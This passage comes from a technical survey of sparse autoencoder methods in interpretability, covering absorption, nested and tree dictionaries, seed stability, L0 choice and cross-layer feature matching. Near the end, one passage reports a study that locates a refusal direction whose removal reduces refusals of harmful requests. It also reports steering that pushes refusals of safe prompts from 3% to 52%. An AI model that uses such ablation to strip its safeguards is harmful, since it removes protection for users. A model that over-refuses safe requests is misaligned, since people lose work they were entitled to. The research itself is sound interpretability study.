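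A broad latent can also fail to fire because of the model itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the broad latents for the letter B tended to miss Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-". For letter latents of the most common type, the probe was typically right on only 36% of the missed tokens, compared with 97% of those on which the latent fired. The model seems to encode the first letter of the missed tokens only weakly, so even a perfect dictionary might not recover it.

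A safer test of absence looks at the whole reconstruction instead of one latent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, do something similar when they score absorption. For each active latent, they calculate how much of the probe direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the main latents add $M$ and the absorbing latents add $A$, the score for that token is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

This detects partial absorption and works at every layer, but unlike ablation, it doesn't show that the model uses the direction. It also needs a probe, which requires labelled examples. An analyst who has both can apply the probe directly to the activations and make a claim of absence that doesn't depend on the dictionary.

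### Nested dictionaries

Better reconstruction alone doesn't remove the gaps. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports that matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left unexplained, reconstruct activations better but have not reduced absorption. Other designs change what the dictionary has to reconstruct.

The best-known is the Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Like a set of Russian dolls, it contains several dictionaries, each made up of the first $m$ latents of the whole. All of them must reconstruct the input:

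$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Bigl\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

plus a term to revive dead latents. In the main experiment, the set of sizes $\mathcal{M}$ was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" appears only in the larger ones. If the S latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $f_1$ and has a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent absorbs $f_1$, this still frees a slot, but the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error rises to 2. This penalty on absorption disappears if both latents first appear at the same level, because every reconstruction then includes both or neither.

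On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse between 4,000 and 65,000 latents in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage over other designs.

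Matryoshka SAEs also did well on two tests of whether ablating a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. These results deserve less weight because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests can fall as an SAE trains. He didn't audit the absorption score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides better support because it uses artificial data with known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best of five designs despite poor reconstruction, though they did worse at low L0, where many of their latents were dead.

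### Trees and subspaces

Matryoshka training encourages a broad latent to keep firing, whereas a tree-structured SAE can enforce it. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns latents to parents and sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. A "short" latent under "starts with S" could then fire only when its parent does. But if the parent fails to fire when it should, all its descendants are set to zero too.

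Latents that fire together don't necessarily share a meaning. In one tree, a latent for time expressions such as "today" also fired weakly whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' decoder directions to resemble the direction of a probe for the child's concept. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for hierarchies in ordinary dictionaries. 70% of the pairs were a genuine category and subtype, such as "news media" and "CNN", when the broader latent fired on under 1% of tokens, but only 3% were when it fired on over 10%.

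Cao and colleagues report that tree SAEs match or beat the best earlier designs on absorption. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs, so this design apparently avoids the loss in reconstruction quality seen in Matryoshka SAEs.

Subspace SAEs replace single directions with groups of directions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) limit the number of active groups but let several directions within a group vary freely. This suits features like the months, which form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. An ordinary dictionary with only one active direction at a time needs at least about twice as many directions to halve its maximum error on a two-dimensional feature, whereas two directions are enough to represent the feature if both can be active at once.

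For month names in Mistral-7B, the researchers selected 77 latents from an ordinary SAE and 8 groups from their own. The two most important groups accounted for 67% of the groups' total activation, while the 12 most important latents accounted for only 28% of the latents' total. Their SAE also showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs on both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but its reconstruction was worse in GPT-2 comparisons with matched budgets.

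### Levels by design

A nested dictionary makes some comparisons easier because an analyst can check a finding at several widths without training separate SAEs, and a broad latent stays the same when finer ones are added. Nested dictionaries are already widely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, the public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, were trained with a Matryoshka loss.

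Someone still has to choose the levels, and that choice affects the result. When Bussmann and colleagues used three levels instead of five, absorption increased and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better. With ten levels, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the predictions less well and the latents were harder to interpret. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's error also increased absorption. They tried drawing the level sizes at random during training, which worked about as well. This avoids fixed boundaries but still requires choosing a distribution to draw from.

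The levels differ in sparsity as well as width. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, L0 rose from 22 in the smallest nested dictionary to 32 in the full one. Nesting also does not ensure that another training run would give the same hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the same useful features may not recur across runs or sparsity levels.

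Nested dictionaries therefore reduce one harmful effect of resolution, the gaps in broad latents, but researchers still choose the resolution of each level when they design the dictionary. If an analyst counted the latents in the first level of Bussmann and colleagues' main dictionary and reported 2,048 broad concepts, the number would come from the training settings and not from Gemma.

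## Different dictionaries of the same size

Two dictionaries with the same width, sparsity setting and training data can still contain different latents, because training starts from random weights. This corresponds to a zoning effect in geography.

### Shared latents and orphans

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the starting weights matter. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in the small language model Pythia-160M. Every SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

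Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them up across dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7, and as an orphan otherwise.

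By this rule, two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionaries for Pythia-160M and rose with longer training.

The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, and the rarest tended to be orphans. But an orphan can be easy to interpret. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its firing well (a score of 0.87). Its partner in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same latent.

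### How often a latent comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the chance of reappearance for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Again only the initial weights differed. For latent $i$ in one dictionary, the reappearance rate is

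$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for latent } i}{95},$$

where a match is any latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

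Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents. The word "phrase" appears in 32% of the labels for stable latents and 4% of those for unstable ones. For example, one unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one fires on reflexive pronouns.

Unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero, removing stable latents reduced explained variance and worsened GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. An unstable latent fires on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%. Four unstable latents therefore fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so rarity doesn't explain the result. Stable latents also reach high activations more often,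 which may account for part of the difference.

As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Dictionaries need much less training to reconstruct activations well than to agree on latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its latents under a strict matching rule. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

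Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there and most were unstable, although their labels could still score well. The recurrence of latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on something the model learned, not only on the SAE procedure.

### A subspace that recurs

A latent may fail to reappear because the new dictionary has nothing in that part of activation space, or because it represents the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues' central result is evidence for the second explanation, in which the dictionaries have different directions but share a subspace (the set of all vectors that a group of directions can combine to produce).

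For example, let dictionary A have three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let dictionary B have ⅓(2, 2, −1), ⅓(−1, 2, 2) and ⅓(2, −1, 2). Both sets are at right angles and cover the same three dimensions. Yet the highest cosine similarity between a latent in A and a latent in B is 0.67, so none of them match. Both dictionaries describe the vector (3, 3, 0) exactly:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
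|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3, 3, 0 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Vector after removing the first latent | (0, 3, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 1.33) |
| Vector after removing all three latents | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The result of ablating one latent depends on the seed, but ablating the whole subspace gives the same result with either dictionary. A claim about the subspace can therefore hold when the corresponding claim about a latent fails.

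In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than equally large sets of stable ones. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a count of dimensions that gives little weight to those the latents barely use, was 59% to 65% of the available 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary also described the unstable latents in other dictionaries well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary from their decoder directions worked about equally well on another.

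Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace covered by the latents for those 20 still agreed across runs more than expected by chance. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that a circular feature has no preferred axes for a dictionary to find.

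The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is very large, though, with an effective rank of 65%, or about 500 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 65% of the variance of vectors spread evenly over the whole space, and 500 dimensions are too many to label as one unit. A useful claim would need smaller recurring subspaces, perhaps one for a particular kind of word fragment, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not isolate any. They also accept that some unstable latents may have a different cause.

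### Why 42% and 75% can both be right

Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents with a match in one other dictionary. The comparable figure from Gerasimov and colleagues is the average reappearance rate of 75%, which is also the average share of latents with a match in one other dictionary. Their 52% is not comparable because it counts only stable latents, which must reappear in nearly all of 95 dictionaries.

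| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | Decoder similarity at least 0.7 |
| Width | 32,768 and 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Activations | MLPs in Pythia-160M and Llama 3 8B | Residual stream in GPT-2 |
| Latents with a match in one other dictionary | 42% and 30% | 75% |

The encoder requirement could explain much of the gap. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), 48% of latents in one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits had decoder matches, but fewer than 2% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The one-to-one pairing matters little, since both teams got nearly the same results when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour instead.

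Width may also contribute, but its effect varies. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share fell at all three layers they tested in Gemma 2 2B but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Training length can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained for eight times as many tokens, which should have increased their overlap. The two studies also used different models and different parts of them, so we can't tell from their figures how much each factor contributes.

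In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to measure consistency routinely. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, which sounds more optimistic than the previous two figures. But their score is an average similarity between paired latents, not a share of latents. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

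### When two matched latents have the same effect

Latents with similar directions do not necessarily have similar effects. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li ablated a latent, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same with its partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

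Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners.

A simple formula shows why a cosine threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation sizes. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the mismatch is

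$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

The lowest possible mismatch is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. With $c = 0.7$, it is at least 0.51, even if the two latents always fire together in the same proportions. For the mismatch to be as low as a quarter, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. This mismatch correctly predicted whether a pair would pass at the model's output in at least about 99% of cases. A decoder similarity of 0.7 may therefore be enough to say that a similar direction has reappeared, but not that ablating it will have the same effect. However, Li's dictionaries were trained on only 4,000 images, and the pass rates for language models could be quite different.

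### Stability and reconstruction by design

The method of enforcing sparsity strongly affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
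| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 design is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations worst. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents in GPT-2. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies that found overlaps above 90% used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. But greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK with an L0 of 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents.

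Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK more consistent than the standard design. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* and note that one possible reason is that the dictionaries had different shares of dead latents. Anyone comparing designs therefore needs to state which latents they counted.

### A wrong L0 gives wrong latents

A low L0 looks best for stability. In the table, reducing TopK's L0 from 80 to 32 more than halves the unstable share, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap at lower L0. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most SAEs already have too low an L0, which makes their latents mix several features.

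Suppose one feature, with direction (1, 0), is present in every token of some set, and another, with direction (0, 1), is present in half of them. The tokens' vectors are then (1, 0) and (1, 1). If only one latent may fire and it points along (1, 0), the average squared error is 0.5. Tilting it by 32 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.19. The tilted latent reconstructs the vectors better but no longer represents either feature alone.

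Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on data made from 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed parts of several features. This SAE had an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 produced by the true feature directions under the same limit, so training at this L0 pushes the dictionary away from the correct latents. With an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many remained correct.

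The mixtures can also be negative. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one may contain a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of Harry Potter. Steering with such a latent could produce combinations that never occurred during the model's training.

The right L0 for a real model is unknown, but similarity between latents may reveal mixing, because latents that contain parts of the same features should point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probing with a few latents also worked best at about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

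This measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the exact optimum. One of the Gemma curves was almost flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The artificial data also shows why agreement between seeds doesn't prove that latents are correct. If training rewards the same mixture of features in every run, all the dictionaries could contain the same latent even though it matches no single feature.

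### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Dictionaries can also agree because they were initialized identically. Archetypal SAEs, a design from Fel and colleagues, make each decoder direction a weighted average of typical activation vectors. Brzozowski and Chung found that the experiments reporting this design's stability started every run with the same decoder directions. With different random starts, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. Gemma Scope raises a similar concern because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every dictionary.

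Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The percentage of live latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at an L0 of 40 the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same units, but they didn't train one.

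Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. Some of its latents became less stable during tuning, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

Two dictionaries with identical decoder directions can still produce different findings. In the first worked example, two different pairs of latents from the same dictionary each described the vector (2, 4) exactly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations, apart from order and sign. They prove that runs agree in this way when reconstruction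 error is low, latents occur in varied enough combinations, and the active latents from any two tokens, taken together, have directions nearly at right angles to one another.

Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) allows negative activations and penalises overlap between directions. A second version also computes activations in several steps. On artificial data with independent directions, the second version raised the average decoder similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. The results for Pythia-160M were mixed:

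| Design | Reconstruction error | Decoder similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE with several encoding steps | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last version reconstructed best but agreed across seeds slightly less than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Most of the improvement in agreement came from allowing negative activations, which by itself made reconstruction worse.

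*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder and searches for the best activations separately for each input. Across 36 configurations on small language and image models, decoder similarity between runs averaged 0.84 and the correlation of activations averaged 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of the six on each measure. The search also makes training require more computation.

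One of their comparisons shows how a consistency score can be misleading. On Pythia-160M, their full method had a decoder similarity of 0.81 and no duplicate latents. Without the penalty on similar latents, the similarity rose to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates.

Agreement between seeds also doesn't show how fine the units should be. With 3,072 latents and an L0 of about 32, Choi and colleagues' method learned one latent for golden retrievers in an image model. With 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128, it learned six related latents, for details such as fur, tails and puppies.

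## The choice of layer

Width, L0 and seed affect how a dictionary divides up one set of activation vectors. Changing the layer replaces those vectors with ones from another stage of the model's computation. In the geographical comparison, this is more like picking a different census year than redrawing the zones. Two layers can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

The choice of layer most closely resembles the modifiable temporal unit problem, in which a result depends on how an analyst divides time. Daily sales figures show when a rush began, while monthly totals may hide it. Similarly, interpretability researchers comparing or merging layers can train a separate dictionary on every layer or every eighth layer, or train one dictionary on all layers together. How much change they find between layers will depend on which they choose.

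### Following a latent from layer to layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a latent at one layer often has a counterpart at the next. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for counterparts in GPT-2 small by correlating the activations of latents in adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. They found a chain of latents for the word "panic" that ran through the first six layers, with correlations of at least 0.97 between neighbours.

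Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same family of GPT-2 dictionaries but compared decoder directions. The results look very different:

| Model | Rule for a match | Transition | Latents without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Activation correlation of at least 0.95 | Every layer | Over 50%, rising to 80% in later layers |
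| GPT-2 small | Decoder similarity of at least 0.3 | Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% |
| | | Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% |
| | | Later | About 30% to 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Decoder similarity of at least 0.3 | Layer 0 to 1 | 82.8% |
| | | Layer 1 to 2 | 51.9% |
| | | Later | Under 5% |

The two methods even give different answers about where GPT-2 changes most. Comparing when latents fire shows the most change in the later layers, while comparing their directions shows it at the first transition. Part of the reason is that the correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict and the cosine similarity threshold of 0.3 is lenient. But two latents can also fire on the same tokens and point in different directions. The "panic" chain crosses the first transition with a correlation of 0.97, although most latents there have no counterpart with a similar direction. A statement such as "most features persist" therefore needs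 to specify both a measure and a threshold.

A latent without a counterpart may represent something the model has dropped, or something the next dictionary failed to capture. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing latents' directions in the next dictionary's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, which makes the second explanation less likely. However, the error would also be small if the next dictionary represented the same feature with several latents, and the test would miss a feature that had changed direction.

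*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched latents from different layers of Gemma 2 2B one to one by their weights, then used a language model to compare the labels of each pair. Similarity declined gradually as the distance between layers grew, but remained substantial for about five layers. But in the early layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning.

Some of that early change came from the dictionaries, whose L0 was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to dictionaries with more even L0, the matched latents gave a better approximation of the next layer's activations. Comparing layers using dictionaries with uneven L0 therefore mixes differences between layers with differences in sparsity.

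Matching can also suggest where a latent came from. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues compared each residual-stream latent with latents from the previous layer's residual stream and from the current layer's MLP and attention outputs. If only the previous residual stream has a close match, the latent was probably carried forward. If only the MLP or attention output has one, the latent is probably new. By this test, fewer new latents appear after layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

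A close match in direction between two latents is good evidence of a causal link, but its absence does little to rule one out. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of a residual-stream latent and an MLP latent that together predict a latent in the next layer (the target) of Pythia-160M. Removing the MLP latent's contribution changed the target by at least two standard deviations in 14.5% of the 262,735 combinations, and in 70% of those where the MLP latent and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

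Yet in 88% of the combinations with strong effects, neither source latent was that similar to the target. The figure was 54% in Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations. Many latents that look new when directions are compared may therefore have identifiable sources in the previous layer.

### One feature, many latents

A feature that persists through ten layers appears as ten latents in a layer-by-layer census, but could appear as one in a joint dictionary. Suppose a model has $L$ layers with $N$ latents each, and a share $p$ of each layer's latents continue one to one from the layer before. Counting each chain once gives

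$$N\,[\,1 + (L-1)(1-p)\,].$$

The GPT-2 dictionaries have 12 layers of 24,576 latents, or 294,912 latents. If 40% of latents continue from each layer to the next, there are about 187,000 distinct chains. If 80% do, there are about 79,000. Changing the matching threshold can therefore more than halve the count, even with the same model and dictionaries.

Large latent counts in the literature are usually sums over layers. Cho and colleagues' 3.9 million latents for six models are one such sum. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the Qwen3 models with at most about 65,000 latents each, so the "millions" in the title must also be a total across layers and sites.

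In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid learning the same information repeatedly. They selected several layers, fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from each to the next, and trained the later layer's dictionary only on what the map could not predict. In Pythia-1.4B with an L0 of 80, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's fell from 0.222 to 0.189. The new dictionaries explained less of the variance in the activations but were usually better for predicting a property of the text from a few latents.

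They also replaced the activations at all four selected layers of Pythia at once with reconstructions. With ordinary dictionaries, this damaged the model's predictions much less than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. This would be expected if several dictionaries lose some of the same information, since the sum includes that loss several times. With the new dictionaries, the combined damage was much closer to the sum at an L0 of 80 or more.

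A latent in one of these dictionaries represents something that was not linearly predictable from the previous selected layer, which was six layers earlier in Pythia. The spacing between selected layers therefore affects what counts as new. In Gemma 2 9B, the maps explained less variance when the layers were further apart.

### Merging the layers

A multi-layer SAE is a single dictionary trained on residual stream vectors from every layer, with each vector as a separate example. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that most latents fired at only one layer on a given token, and that this layer varied from token to token. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

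They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a latent fires. For example, a latent might fire only at layer 2 on one token, only at layer 5 on another, and only at layer 8 on a third. Its variance is 6 over all three tokens but 0 within each token. A latent that fires equally at all three layers on every token has a variance of 6 both over all tokens and within each token. In the Pythia models, the variance within a token was only about 1% to 10% of a latent's overall variance, so the latents were much more like the first example.

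One possible explanation is that a feature's direction drifts from layer to layer, so that different latents represent it at different layers and even a joint dictionary would count it several times. But when Lawson and colleagues translated every layer's vectors into coordinates closer to those of the final layer, the pattern remained broadly the same. Drift that such a translation can correct is therefore not the whole explanation.

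Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, allow for drift by giving each latent a separate direction at every layer. If $x^{\ell}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, then

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{\ell} W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{enc}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} f + b_{dec}^{\ell}.$$

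A crosscoder latent has one activation per token, shared by all layers. This lets a single latent capture a feature that persists across layers, but it hides the layer at which the feature first appears on a given token. If a model detects sarcasm at layer 5 in easy sentences and at layer 15 in hard ones, a single latent can't show the difference, because the relative sizes of its contributions to the layers are the same on every token. Lawson and colleagues abandoned a similar design partly because it made the flow of information hard to follow.

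Merging can also make a latent look more persistent across layers than it is. *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers drive the activation of the average latent in a standard crosscoder. The latent still appears to span the model because its decoder vectors have similar lengths at many layers.

Cross-layer transcoders merge computations instead of representations. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a latent that reads from one layer can help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If five MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, one latent can represent all five steps. The resulting diagram is simpler, but it doesn't show whether the later MLPs depended on the outputs of the earlier ones.

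### Quality by depth and site

He and colleagues trained dictionaries at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They measured how much of the variance in the activations each dictionary explained, and how well the model predicted text when its reconstructions replaced the activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a parallel project, covers only the residual stream.

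In Qwen3-1.7B, with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160, reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1. They were much worse in layers 2 to 4, then improved gradually from layer 5 to layer 27. Reconstructions of attention outputs were worse overall, and less stable with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. The 65,000-latent dictionary also explained relatively little of the variance in the attention output at layer 2.

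The two measures rank the sites differently. In Qwen3-4B, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the dictionaries explained a high share of the variance in attention outputs but preserved the model's predictions worst there. They explained notably less of the variance in middle-layer MLP outputs but preserved predictions better. A researcher who picks the site with the best reconstruction may therefore pick the one where reconstruction errors harm the model's predictions most.

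He et al. did not score labels, so it is not known whether the dip in layers 2 to 4 also affects interpretability. Evidence from other models suggests that comparing layers by their labels can be misleading. In GPT-2, Balcells et al. found a latent labelled "words related to padding or cushioning" that actually fires on "pad" and "pads". Its counterpart in the next layer had a label about flat surfaces, so someone comparing only the labels would have concluded that the meaning had changed, even though the two latents had a correlation of 0.99.

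### What "at layer L" can mean

A single-layer dictionary can show that a latent at layer 12 tracks some property X. People often state this as "the model represents X at layer 12", which can suggest several stronger claims:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| X first becomes readable at layer 12 | The same test at earlier layers, with comparable dictionaries |
| Layer 12 computes X | Interventions on that layer's attention and MLP outputs |
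| The model uses X at layer 12 | Interventions that separate layer 12's own use of X from later layers' use |
| X is specific to layer 12 | Tests at earlier and later layers |

The same layer number can refer to different points in the computation. Balcells and colleagues read the residual stream before each layer, while He and colleagues read it after, so the first team's "layer 8" is the second team's "layer 7".

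In a study of refusals, He and colleagues swept over layers, computing the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests at each one. They then chose the direction whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests, subject to limits on side effects. The best layer was 18 in Qwen3-1.7B and 19 in Qwen3-4B. At layer 19, steering with one latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set from 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%.

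This is good evidence that a latent at layer 19 can cause refusals. It doesn't show that refusal is located there, because the sweep excluded the last fifth of the layers and the researchers looked for latents only at the best-scoring layer. That layer may also be barely better than its neighbours, so reporting the whole curve is more informative than reporting only the best layer.

The best layer can also depend on the strength of the intervention. When Laptev and colleagues suppressed a theme of scientific concepts in Gemma 2 2B, one layer at a time, stronger interventions worked best at earlier layers. Suppressing the theme at several layers worked better than suppressing it at any single layer, which would make sense if later layers can restore some of what an intervention removes.

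Ablation has a similar limitation, since it doesn't show which layer uses the information it removes. Cho and colleagues removed latents that respond to a single word, and the model's score for that word fell in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. Removing latents from early layers mainly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing them from late layers changed the output directly. If ablating a latent at layer 3 changes the output, the model uses that information somewhere from layer 3 onward, possibly at layer 20.

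## Counts, shares and overlaps measured over latents

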